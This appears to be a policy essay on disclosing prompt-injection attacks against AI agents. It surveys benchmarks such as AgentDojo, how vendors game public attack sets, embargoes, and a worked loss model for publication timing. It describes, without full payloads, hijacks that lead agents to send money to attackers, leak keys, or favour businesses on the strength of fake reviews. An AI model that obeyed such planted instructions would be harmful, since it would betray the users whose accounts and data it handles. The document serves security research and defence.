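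Some attacks also need more than a payload. The instruction that hijacked Cline's agent was short and in plain English, but stealing the release keys required knowing how GitHub stores files between jobs. Khan's public tool automated this step. His tests also showed that Cline was vulnerable, so the attacker didn't have to look for a target. A finder who leaves out the payload but publishes a tool and names an unfixed target may still give attackers most of what they need.

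### What nobody has measured

No study has yet measured how often agents in ordinary use obey planted instructions. Researchers could estimate this with decoy agents, like the decoy computers used in earlier studies of software attacks. The decoy agents would browse real websites and receive real mail but hold only fake credentials. The researchers would record what each agent read and did.

No one has measured how many attacks publication causes. That would require comparing published techniques with similar ones that stayed private. If weekly attacks using a published technique rose from 10 to 30, while attacks using a similar private technique rose from 10 to 20, publication might account for about 10 of the 20 extra weekly attacks. As with software flaws, the comparison would be misleading if researchers tended to publish techniques that attackers were about to discover anyway.

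AI companies are best placed to check whether attackers use published techniques because they can search their own records. When a company receives a private report, it could count how often the technique has already appeared and keep counting after publication. It would have to look for paraphrases as well as exact copies, and would still miss some. If attackers were already using the technique, the finder would have good reason to publish a warning early. If use rose sharply after publication, the next finder would have reason to withhold more details.

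## Should libraries of attack scenarios be open?

A scenario library supplies simulated tasks for testing agents but not the attacks themselves, so publishing it gives attackers very little. Deciding whether to publish attacks that work on current models is much harder, and researchers have reached quite different conclusions.

### What is in a scenario library

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the library that many later studies use. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The table shows the parts of one of the banking scenarios.

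| Part | Banking example |
|---|---|
| User's task | Pay the bill in a particular file |
| Simulated data | Invented accounts, transactions and files |
| Tools | Functions for reading files, making transfers and so on |
| Place for the attack | A gap in something the agent reads, such as the text of the bill |
| Forbidden action | Send money to the attacker's account |
| Automatic scoring | One check for whether the agent paid the bill, another for whether the attacker got the money |

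Testers can pair any user task with any forbidden action in the same setting. The bank setting has 16 user tasks and nine forbidden actions, which makes 144 scenarios. The whole library began with 97 user tasks, 27 forbidden actions and 629 scenarios.

Pairing also makes the library easy to extend. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the library had 949 scenarios by October 2025. The workspace now has 14 forbidden actions instead of six, and pairing the eight new ones with its 40 user tasks accounts for all 320 extra scenarios.

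After each run, a program checks the simulated data to see what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model to score the runs, because an attack that hijacked the agent might hijack the grader too. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena used an AI grader, but Dziemian and colleagues removed the attacker's text from the transcript before the grader read it.

To test a new attack in AgentDojo, someone writes a short function that takes the attacker's task as input and returns the text to insert at each injection point. AgentDojo also comes with a few attacks, and the usual one is a generic message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's.

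### What outsiders did with an open library

Because AgentDojo is an open library, the US government's CAISI could adapt it for a January 2025 study. Its staff spent several days fixing and extending AgentDojo, adding scenarios in which the attacker wants the agent to run an untrusted program, send away all of the user's cloud files, or email a suspicious link to everyone the user is meeting. They then tested an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about three months old.

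The strongest attack already in the library succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and measured them on others, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks it was developed on. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

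CAISI also repeated attacks aimed at five forbidden actions, 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. As in the later tests of Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose less than it would have if the attempts had been independent, presumably because attacks failed far more consistently for some actions than for others.

The model is now obsolete, so the percentages don't apply to current agents. But the gap between 11% and 81% is still a useful warning about tests that rely on public attacks.

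CAISI, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute, published its improvements to the library. AgentDojo's maintainers adopted most of the bug fixes and the new data-theft tasks, according to the catalogue entry for CAISI's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025). But according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version for the UK institute's testing software, the stronger attacks are not publicly available. Outsiders can therefore rerun the test that gave 11% but not the one that gave 81%.

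Open code also lets outsiders check published claims. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used four public benchmarks to test a simple defence in which a second language model removes suspicious instructions from everything the agent's tools return. On AgentDojo, the defence cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 58% to zero. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy. They also couldn't fully reproduce the results of several published defences. They found bugs and poor measurements in the benchmarks and released corrected versions. One benchmark, for example, had counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a certain tool, even if the tool did something harmless.

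Errors like these can go unnoticed for a long time because the results look plausible. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) also reports subtle defects in an earlier benchmark that had produced believable numbers.

Vendors' scores on an open library are hard to compare if they come from different versions of it. Inspect Evals lists two results for the same version of GPT-4o under the same standard attack, 47.7% on AgentDojo's own leaderboard and 31.4% in the UK version. The two benchmark versions may differ in their tasks or in how they run the agent. A customer who compared one vendor's score on the original with another's on the UK version could easily choose the weaker product. Open code at least lets the customer run both products on the same version.

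An open library should also test whether agents can still complete ordinary tasks, because an agent could avoid every hijacking by refusing everything. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences and found that two filters with low attack success rates reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half. InjecAgent, another benchmark that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used, can't measure this loss because it doesn't score the user's task.

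### How a public attack goes stale

A defence can learn to recognise a public attack without getting any better at resisting others. Ma and colleagues measured this by letting a language model rewrite the attacks. Their program, AutoDojo, works as follows:

1. It tries some existing attacks on the defended agent and ranks them by how often they succeed.
2. A language model suggests why some did better than others.
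3. The same model writes a new attack, and the program tests it and adds it to the ranking.
4. After six rounds, the program keeps the best new attack.

The model that writes the attacks receives only the success rate of each one, with no information about which defence the agent has. The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Success of the standard public attack | Success after rewriting |
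|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI, a filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT, which restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard seemed to block the public attack every time, but more than a quarter of the rewritten attacks got through. Rewriting did little against defences that track where information comes from, because those don't depend on how the attacker words the instruction.

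A low score on a public attack may not be due to the defence. The standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence. A company could put a useless filter in front of that model and truthfully advertise an attack success rate close to zero.

Scenarios age more slowly than payloads, but they can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves for outside material to specify. Against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, rewritten attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user specified everything, and 54% when the user asked for something like completing every item on an online to-do list. A vendor could improve its score by choosing a library with mostly precise requests, which would be harder to do unnoticed if the tasks were public.

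Vendors can also train their models on the public test. If a vendor adds the public payloads to its training data and rewards the model for ignoring them, the model may learn to be suspicious of instructions in emails, or only of a few familiar phrases. Either would improve its result on the test, but only the first would protect users. A developer can also train on the benchmark by accident, by collecting text from websites that include it.

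Keeping some attacks private is a simple way to check whether a vendor has fitted its model to the public ones. Suppose the same people write 400 attacks at the same time and publish a random half. If 2% of the public attacks and 20% of the private ones later succeed against a model, the 20% figure has a margin of error of about five or six percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap, and the vendor has probably fitted the model to the public half.

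Private attacks don't stay private forever, because testing a model on its maker's servers lets the company record them. A private set therefore needs to be replaced regularly, for example with attacks from the Arena's planned quarterly competitions or from AutoDojo, which can produce new ones on demand.

### Why a benchmark differs from a bug report

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, faced the same questions with jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports results from October for eight models that anyone can download. Known jailbreaking methods raised the share of unsafe responses from 11% to 19%. The benchmark doesn't cover agents, but the reasoning about what to release applies to them too.

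A bug report describes one defect, which the vendor can confirm privately. A benchmark publicly compares several companies' products. Customers may act on the results, and a company with a bad score will want to dispute it, so the benchmark's publishers need to show their evidence. But publishing the exact prompts would help attackers and make it harder to tell whether the next model had trained on them.

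A library of attack scenarios loses much of its value as a test once vendors have the scenarios, whereas publishing a fixed bug doesn't undo the fix.

*MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents find flaws in mobile apps, is an easier case because each flaw has its own vendor and fix. Its creators found 23 unknown flaws and reported each one to the app's maintainers. They released test material for five flaws that were already public and will add the rest as fixes ship. A hijacking payload that works on nine companies' models has no single fix that would make it clear when to publish.

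MLCommons published its methods, its scoring rules and an overall grade for each model. It withheld the attack prompts, templates and code, but keeps full records for authorised auditors and researchers. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks, but a company with a bad grade might reasonably want a reviewer from outside the consortium.

The benchmark uses already known attack methods, so withholding the prompts probably does more to prevent training on the test than to prevent misuse. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that these models may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. If so, a model can already get a good score by recognising the style of an attack, and publishing the prompts would make this easier.

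### Who gets which attacks

The Arena's organisers set more levels of access to their material than most. They released the scenarios, the software and 95 attacks to the public. Each partner company also got the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the two government institutes got everything. Other people can ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark of 2,679 attacks for them.

The 95 public attacks are about 3.5% of that benchmark. Checking that none of them worked on a closed model was sensible, but the organisers generally ran each attack only once per model. An attack that works one time in 20 on some closed model would fail in a single run 95% of the time, so the check would probably miss it. Running each attack a few more times would have taken little effort and made the check much stronger.

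Testing agents on request gives a small company a score without giving it a file of attacks. This protects the attacks only partly, because they will appear in the company's logs if it runs the agent on its own servers. The company also needs to see what went wrong to fix the agent, so the score alone won't help much.

The organisers of the earlier competition, which drew 1.8 million attempts, chose 4,700 attacks for their benchmark. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes their plan for a private leaderboard, updated through later competitions, to prevent misuse and training on known attacks. A leaderboard lets customers compare models, but it can't help a developer test an unusual product.

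Other papers release their attacks on request. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) sets out a plan to publish the scenarios, scoring rules and testing software, but to give the payloads only to verified researchers. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which studies instructions that wait for a trigger, is stricter. It withholds its dataset until every affected vendor has had the standard time to respond, and offers even its detector only to vetted researchers. There is some reason to restrict the detector, since an attacker with a copy could practise getting past it, but the restriction also keeps it from most of the people who could use it.

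Researchers who withhold attacks can still let others check the results later. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, keeps a public set of material with cleaned-up prompts and a restricted set with full transcripts. Reviewers and affected companies can get the restricted set, along with a cryptographic commitment. This is usually a short code computed from the archive, and changing a single character of the archive would give a different code. An auditor who receives the archive a year later can recompute the code to confirm that nobody has altered anything. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* withholds its attacks until the final version of the paper appears, but records a code of this kind for them.

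These codes take almost no effort to produce and rule out one kind of cheating. They can't show that the original experiment was sound, and they are useful only if somebody independent can eventually open the archive. Tying the release date to a paper's final version is also a little arbitrary, since vendors' progress on repairs doesn't depend on when the paper is finished.

### Publishing the defence first

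In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), Zendel, Levy and colleagues studied fake reviews that contain an invented safety warning about a business. The reviews give an agent no instructions, but it often rejects the business and recommends the attacker's instead. The researchers told the makers of every model, browser agent and filter they tested, and started a 90-day embargo, which they extend if a fix is under way.

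One group of researchers will release its full set of payloads only after the embargo, to people who ask for it and accept terms limiting it to research. The group has already shared its defence, which it sent to each vendor and printed in full in its paper. The defence is a paragraph that tells the agent to look for independent confirmation before it rejects a business on safety grounds. It reduced the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6% on three models.

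Anyone who builds an agent can add the defensive paragraph today. Attackers can read it too, and Zendel and colleagues tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it. An attacker who knew about it could post the same false warning from several accounts in different words. The paper also explains how the reviews work and prints a shortened example of each type, so the restricted payloads would save an attacker some writing but not much else. Publishing the defence therefore probably helps users more than restricting the payloads does.

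Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, used a similar schedule for 33 flaws in software that lets agents buy things. Louck told the three developers on 6 July and set the embargo to end on 4 October. The defence was available immediately, while the exploit code and the exact locations of the flaws stayed private. Most of these are ordinary software flaws that a developer can repair, so it made sense to allow 90 days for repairs. The delay may not have achieved much in Google's case, however, because its bounty programme declined the reports.

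| Source | Public straight away | Restricted | Who can get the restricted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Scenarios, software, 95 attacks | The other attacks | Partner companies and two governments |
| Maple and colleagues | Methods and overall grades | Prompts, templates, code | Authorised auditors and researchers |
| Schwarz | Cleaned-up prompts and scoring rules | Full transcripts | Reviewers and affected companies |
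| Zendel and colleagues | The defence and shortened examples | All payloads | Researchers on request, after the embargo |
| Louck | The defence | Exploit code and locations | Everyone, after the embargo |
| Ma and colleagues | Scenarios, payloads and the program that writes them | – | – |

### The case for releasing everything

Ma and colleagues released AutoDojo with a library of ready-made attacks for different models and defences. *DefenseComposer* (2026) also releases its payloads and an automated search for new ones. The paper acknowledges that people could reuse them against real agents, but aims to let others study independently how defences fail.

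*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) didn't notify any vendor, because its attacks belong to a known class and don't exploit a defect in any one product. It screened the material before release and considered the remaining risk proportionate to the material's value for defence. The argument that the attacks belong to a known class is stronger for techniques than for payloads. Everyone in the field knows that instructions in an email can hijack an agent, but a particular text that does so reliably may still be new.

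If anyone can use a program such as AutoDojo to generate working attacks in six rounds, there is less reason to withhold a list of payloads. But releasing the program also helps attackers. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 23% for the best of four earlier methods given the same number of tries. Ma and colleagues expect AutoDojo to improve as the language models that write its attacks improve.

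### Who is shut out

Small developers lose the most when only large companies and governments can access current attacks. A small company that built an assistant on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025 and tested it with everything in AgentDojo would have measured an attack success rate of about 11%. It might have decided that this was acceptable, even though CAISI knew of attacks that worked 81% of the time.

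The company couldn't have retrained the model, but it could have removed the assistant's ability to send files or required approval for payments. It could have done this without seeing the attacks, as long as it knew that the public test was badly misleading, which CAISI reported. A government or company that withholds its attacks can still publish how often they succeed, which gives small developers much of the benefit at very little risk.

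Independent researchers may need the attacks themselves, because another person's summary won't tell them much about whether a new filter works or a published success rate is right. Researchers at well-known universities can usually prove who they are to get access, but this may be much harder for a self-employed security researcher or a student in a country with few AI laboratories. Independent researchers like these find many of the flaws.

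Gatekeepers may also have interests of their own. Gray Swan sells security testing, so a request for its benchmark could come from a competitor. Requests for Zendel and colleagues' payloads go to one author's personal email address, and that author may no longer be answering in five years. A government institute or a university library would be a more durable place to keep such material, but would need staff to handle requests.

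### What attackers gain from open payloads

How much a public payload helps attackers depends mainly on whether it still works. An attacker who sent AgentDojo's standard message to 1,000 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could expect about three successes. A payload that works half the time would produce about 500. Withholding the AgentDojo message would inconvenience researchers and protect almost nobody, but publishing the more effective payload could do serious harm.

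Old payloads can still be harmful because companies keep using old and cheap models. The standard message, from 2024, still worked on most of AgentDojo's scenarios when Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o in 2025. Anyone who releases a set of payloads should therefore test them on the models people use, including the cheap ones, and run each attack several times.

The payloads that still work are the most useful for testing defences, so this rule keeps the best material from small developers. Testing on request could partly make up for this if the results also showed which kinds of task the agent failed on. For example, a developer who learns that the agent is safe when it pays a named bill, but not when it works through a to-do list, knows where to require approval. An attacker who saw the same report would learn which tasks to target but would still have to write the attack.

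## When should a technique be published if no patch is coming?

A disclosure deadline gives a vendor time to finish a patch. But a company that learns of a model-level weakness may have only a better filter to release on day 90, and the finder still has to decide when to publish.

This problem arose as early as 3 May 2022, when the AI security company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI. According to Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities*, GPT-3 had no quick fix and was still vulnerable months later, when other researchers found the weakness and the news spread on Twitter. That ended the secrecy, and Preamble published its report on 22 September, 142 days after sending it, according to *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Few agents had access to anyone's mail or files then, so the delay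 probably did little damage.

Finders have since tried or proposed five policies: publishing at once, publishing after a fixed embargo, waiting for the next model, never releasing working payloads, and releasing a warning and a defence before the technique.

### Publishing at once, as with malware

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity who later reconstructed the attack on Cline, argues for immediate publication in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025). He says that blocking one prompt does little for users, because another one often turns up the same day, and that calling the problem "fixed" gives customers a false sense of security. He would treat successful prompts like malware. Defenders publicly share information about a new malicious program as soon as they can, rather than privately reporting it to Microsoft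 as a flaw in Windows.

The comparison holds in some ways. An agent has to read text its maker has never seen, just as an operating system has to run unfamiliar programs, so neither company can remove the danger with a patch. Bargury also thinks customers need to see attacks succeed before they can decide how much power to give an agent.

But defenders usually share information about malware that criminals are already using. A researcher who invents a hijacking technique may be the only person who has it, in which case publishing it gives attackers something new.

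Another difference, which Bargury mentions himself, is that defenders mostly publish a malicious file's hash, a short code computed from the file. A company can search its computers for files with the same hash, but an attacker can't use the hash to rebuild the program. A hash of a hijacking payload would be almost useless, because changing one word of the payload changes the hash. To help defenders recognise a payload, the finder has to publish something much closer to the payload.

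Customers may not need the payload to make the decisions Bargury cares about. In his comments on *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, he endorses the advice to assume that any AI system can be hacked. A business that follows this advice will limit its agent's permissions whether or not it has seen the latest attack. A demonstration and a success rate would probably persuade any that need convincing.

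Bargury would still privately report flaws in an agent's architecture, since a vendor can make a risky choice without realising it. This approach is hard to apply because a single discovery often includes both an architectural flaw and a prompt that exploits it.

The security writer Daniel Miessler prefers to treat prompt injection as an active vulnerability, so that defenders keep trying to reduce the risk. But in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, he agrees with Sam Altman, who told him that solving it would take a fundamental advance in computer science. When to publish depends more on who already has the technique and what users can do about it than on whether prompt injection counts as malware or a vulnerability.

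Some researchers publish quickly because their attacks are easy to carry out. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a jailbreak that the researchers reported to OpenAI before publishing, and argues that hiding the method would give little security because anyone who can write a prompt can use it. But an attack that is easy to use can still be hard to find, since a specialist may need months to develop a payload that anyone can then paste in.

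### Keeping a fixed embargo

A fixed embargo prevents a company from delaying publication indefinitely. *SkillSecurer* (2026), a study of add-on "skills" that give agents new abilities, applies the usual software embargo to hijacking. It gives the skills' makers 90 days and meanwhile withholds the names of the vulnerable skills and the detailed instructions for exploiting them.

Zenity, the company Bargury co-founded, has a similar rule. Its *Coordinated Disclosure Policy* lets it publish 90 days after the first report or when a fix comes out, whichever is sooner. Zenity tries to contact the vendor again if the report hasn't been acknowledged within 15 days, and it won't use a reporting channel that requires a confidentiality agreement. The policy covers vulnerabilities in general, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Bargury's essay, but it shows that even a company whose co-founder favours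 sharing prompts openly sees some use in waiting.

Johann Rehberger's month of AI bugs is a good example of what happens when an embargo ends without a fix. He wrote in several posts, in a passage Willison quotes, that he was publishing so users could protect themselves and make informed decisions about risk. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) adds that he wanted to hold unresponsive vendors accountable.

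As with Devin, though, the embargo kept the attack from criminals but also kept the advice from customers. Whoever finds a technique can avoid this by publishing the advice before the attack.

An embargo is also less useful once a company has declined the report, as Google did when Louck reported flaws in its shopping software. Louck still kept the embargo, and there was some reason to wait because two other developers hadn't yet responded.

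### Waiting for the next model

If only retraining can weaken a technique, waiting for the next model seems natural. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), which describes a jailbreak, comes close to this position. The researchers held back their findings, without naming an end date, to give companies significant time because such attacks are "inherently complex to fix".

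Their experience also shows why waiting can fail. They wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, but received no meaningful feedback. They then emailed individual researchers there, one of whom promised to pass the report on. The next model is no more likely to resist the attack if the report never reaches the people who train it. A finder should therefore wait for a new model only if the company confirms that it will use the report in training and says roughly when the model will be ready.

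Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that such repairs have to be slow. They point out that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If these methods also work for hijacking, a company may need a few weeks to build a filter instead of months to train a model.

But a quick filter may not stop someone who adapts the attack. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists six detection systems that attackers originally bypassed less than 12% of the time, but that adaptive attackers bypassed between 78% and 93% of the time. A short embargo can still be useful, because the filter should stop people who merely copy the published payload, but a longer one makes sense only if the company is doing more than adding a filter.

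Some customers will also stay on the old model, so a finder who waits until nobody uses it could wait for years.

### Never releasing working payloads

Disesdi Susanna Cox, an AI security writer, argued in November 2025 that testers should never publish working attack prompts because no one can patch the underlying weakness. Blocking even 50,000 prompts leaves almost unlimited variations, and an attacker can keep changing any published prompt until a new version succeeds. Cox therefore thinks security companies with public prompt collections endanger their own clients.

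Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, rejects the comparison between prompt injection techniques and zero-day exploits, which most security researchers agree not to publish immediately. He argues that defenders can reduce the risk of prompt injection without removing it. A control that stops 50% to 90% of attacks is valuable, and defenders build better controls when they understand the attacks. He also thinks capable attackers already know how to generate and combine prompts automatically.

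Miessler's evidence that publishing attacks helps defenders more than attackers is weak. It comes from research by his own AI system, which he admits gave mixed results. His argument about automation is stronger, but a tested payload still saves an attacker a lot of trial and error against a model that is hard to hijack.

They disagree less about payloads than they seem to. Miessler says that he and the testers he knows don't publish prompts that worked on real customers, though they may share the general technique. Defenders who know the technique can write their own test prompts, so withholding the payload usually hinders them only slightly.

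Withholding attacks isn't a defence, though some researchers treat it as one. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released their code or prompts. The other half withheld them, and the reviewers found no other concrete countermeasure in those papers. They also offered even generic defensive advice less often than the papers that released their material.

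Researchers can also easily withhold the wrong thing. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small jailbreaking study, withheld its prompts but released the AI model that wrote them. That model jailbroke leading models in four of 15 conversations, and someone with enough computing power could use it to write more prompts.

### Warning users first

A staged release publishes different parts of a discovery at different times. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something like this for jailbreaks. All the affected companies would learn of a jailbreak at the same time, under a limited embargo. After a fix or an agreed period, the finder could describe the work in general terms but would keep the full prompts private. Some bounty contracts rule out this later disclosure. Participants in Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, for example, may not discuss even resolved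 findings without the company's consent.

For hijacking, a good reason to put the warning first is that users may be relying on a defence that doesn't work. Zendel and colleagues tested their fake safety reviews on two commercial injection detectors. One let every review through, and the other let through 78%. A company using either detector would have had no reason to think it was exposed. In tests of the reviews on real products, Microsoft's Edge browser with Copilot recommended the attacker's business in all 20 trials, and Perplexity's Comet browser did so in 60%.

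*PAST2HARM* (2026), which reports a jailbreak, deliberately proposes no defence, because an untested one can make the problem look solved and draw attention to one remedy too soon. It also favours disclosing the jailbreak quickly over a more comprehensive study that would have taken another six months. The concern about untested defences is reasonable, but it applies more to filters and special instructions than to limits on what an agent can do. A hijacker can't use an agent to send money if the agent has no ability to send it, however new the technique is.

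### Putting numbers on the choice

We can compare these policies using Arora, Telang and Xu's model of disclosure deadlines, replacing the patch date with the date a company retires its AI model. The numbers below are invented for illustration and don't come from their paper.

Suppose a company will retire a vulnerable model after 180 days and won't patch it before then. If attackers have the technique for $y$ days, users lose $25y^2$ units. Losses accelerate as more attackers learn to use the technique, so users lose 2,500 units in ten days and 10,000 in 20. The 25 only sets the scale. Some users can protect themselves completely, with negligible effort or expense, once they know what to do.

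If attackers are equally likely to find the technique on any of the next 300 days, the expected loss from saying nothing is

$$\int_0^{180} 25(180-x)^2\,\frac{dx}{300}=162{,}000.$$

If the finder publishes everything immediately, attackers have the technique for all 180 days. If no users can protect themselves, they lose $25\times180^2=810{,}000$ units, five times as much as if the finder stays silent. Immediate publication is therefore better than silence only if more than 80% of users can protect themselves.

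If attackers are certain to find the technique within 60 days, with each day equally likely, staying silent causes 570,000 units of harm. Immediate publication is then better if more than about 30% of users can protect themselves.

The table shows expected losses when half of users can protect themselves, assuming a warning explains how without revealing the technique.

| What the finder does | Attackers find it within 300 days | Attackers find it within 60 days |
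|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 162,000 | 570,000 |
| Publishes everything immediately | 405,000 | 405,000 |
| Publishes everything on day 90 | 151,875 | 333,750 |
| Warns immediately, publishes the technique on day 90 | 141,750 | 285,000 |
| Warns immediately, publishes the technique after retirement | 81,000 | 285,000 |

An immediate warning gives the best result in both columns. Publishing the technique on day 90 instead of after retirement adds 60,750 units to the losses if attackers are slow to find it, but adds nothing if they find it within 60 days, because they already have it.

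The results depend heavily on how fast attackers find the technique. At about 20% a year, the higher of two rates that researchers estimated for software flaws in 2017, immediate publication would require roughly 97% of users to be able to protect themselves. Hijacking techniques may become known faster. Other people found prompt injection within five months of Preamble's report, and Aikido published a method much like Aonan Guan's "Comment and Control" two months after Guan privately reported his. But these examples may overstate the speed, because they include only techniques that someone else did find.

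AI could make rediscovery faster still. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the abstract of an article by cybersecurity adviser Melissa Hathaway, who argues that AI now finds exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. She was writing about ordinary software, and nobody has measured how quickly AI finds hijacking techniques.

The squared loss matters less. If each day of exposure did the same damage, the thresholds would fall from 80% to 70% and from 30% to about 17%.

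### Could the warning give the technique away?

A warning is less useful if attackers can work out the technique from it. Let $s$ be the share of users who can protect themselves and $q$ the chance that the warning immediately gives the technique away. With the 300-day assumption, warning users is better than silence if

$$(1-s)\bigl(162{,}000+648{,}000\,q\bigr)<162{,}000,$$

or, more simply, if $q<\dfrac{s}{4(1-s)}$. If half of the users can protect themselves, the warning is worth giving as long as the chance is below 25%. If only a fifth can, it has to be below about 6%. With the 60-day assumption and half of the users able to protect themselves, the warning is better than silence even if it certainly gives the technique away.

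In ordinary software, attackers now need very little information to find a flaw. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) describes a report by Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml. His website received requests testing for a flaw within about ten minutes after a patch for it was shared for discussion. He then showed that his own coding agents could find a flaw from a slight hint.

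A leak in October 2026 had a similar effect. Two CVE numbers for serious flaws in the programming language PHP began circulating, without technical details, two days before the fixes were due. One of the security firms that had reported the flaws then mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. According to the PHP Foundation, which Willison quotes, the video revealed only limited details but helped people develop exploits faster. A video made to show customers a convincing hijacking may also reveal more than its maker intends.

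In both cases attackers had the source code as well as a warning, and in the OCaml case they also had the patch. Attackers can't inspect a closed model's code in the same way, but once they hear it has a weakness, they can test thousands of prompts on it. A warning that names the product, the type of document and the harmful action would narrow that search considerably. A general warning, such as "Don't let an agent that reads strangers' mail send money without approval", would give them almost no new information.

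Sometimes a defence cannot be described without revealing the attack. Anyone who reads Zendel and colleagues' defensive paragraph, for example, can guess that fake safety warnings work. In the illustration, a warning that is certain to reveal the technique is worthwhile only if more than 80% of users protect themselves. If protection removes only 95% of their losses, the required share rises to about 84%. Enough users might be protected if a few large companies add the paragraph to their agents for every customer, but probably not if each small business has to add it.

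### What the calculation leaves out

The most important thing the calculation leaves out is pressure on the company. It assumes that the model stays vulnerable for 180 days whatever the finder does. If immediate publication made the company retire or repair the model by day 80, users would lose 160,000 units, slightly less than with silence, even if none of them could protect themselves. If half could protect themselves, publication would still do less harm than silence as long as the company acted by about day 113.

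Publishing a technique can't always make a company move much faster, because retraining takes time even when everyone treats it as urgent. A private report with a firm publication date may also create most of the pressure that immediate publication would. But if the company ignores the report, as Cline ignored Adnan Khan's, publication may be the only way left to put pressure on it.

A short delay usually makes sense when a partial fix is possible. If a company can have a filter ready by day 30 that stops most copies of the attack, publishing on day 31 does much less harm than publishing on day one. Waiting another 60 days gains little unless the company is working on a better fix.

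The calculation also counts only the people who already use the model. A business that hasn't chosen an agent could use published success rates to buy a safer one, or decide not to give the agent access to its bank account. Other researchers could use the technique to develop defences for future models. These benefits may be large, but they are hard to estimate, and the finder can provide some of them without publishing a payload.

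These omissions matter because, in the illustration, publishing the technique after a good warning never helps anyone, since everyone who can protect themselves has already done so. The reasons to publish it eventually are to pressure companies, inform buyers and help research. Publication may also persuade users who could have protected themselves but ignored the warning.

Immediate publication can also increase losses for some users even when it reduces the average. Under the 300-day assumption, a user without a workaround loses five times as much with immediate publication as with silence. A warning that doesn't reveal the technique leaves that user no worse off than silence does.

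### Timelines for four cases

The best time to publish depends on how long the weakness will last, how many companies it affects and whether attackers already know the technique. In every case, the finder should first report it privately to those companies.

| Case | Warning and defence | Technique | Working payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product-level flaw | With the fix or at the deadline, earlier if a workaround reveals little | With the fix or at the deadline | After users have the fix |
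| Technique for one model | Immediately, in general terms | When most users have a more resistant model, or on an agreed final date | After the model is retired |
| Technique that transfers | Immediately, in general terms | On one fixed date for all companies | Vetted testers only, while it still works |
| Technique already in use | Within days | As much as defenders need to recognise it, within days | Shared privately with companies and security firms |

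The ordinary software timetable works well for a product-level flaw, because a fix is coming, perhaps quickly. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a case in which the US government's CAISI combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking to take control of ChatGPT Agent sessions. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. In another case, GitHub Copilot could change a setting that let it run commands without the user's approval. Maloyan and Namiot report that Microsoft fixed this by requiring the user to turn the setting on.

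The sooner a fix will arrive, the stronger the case for keeping the flaw secret until then. Under the 300-day assumption, if a fix arrived on day 30, immediate publication would be better than silence only if about 97% of users could protect themselves. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder should publish a workaround and a list of affected versions, but may have reason to hold back the payload a little longer.

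If a technique works on only one model, waiting for the company's next model is more reasonable than in the other cases, because that model may end most of the danger. Anthropic's recent releases have been roughly 11 weeks apart. If every customer moved to a resistant model after 11 weeks, immediate publication would be better than silence only if more than 91% of users could protect themselves.

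Customers don't all switch to the new model at once, however, and the company could keep selling the old one for years. The finder should agree on a final publication date at the start. If the company confirms that it is training against the technique, 180 days may be reasonable. If it doesn't reply, there is little reason to wait longer than 90 days. Customers still using the old model need a general warning in either case.

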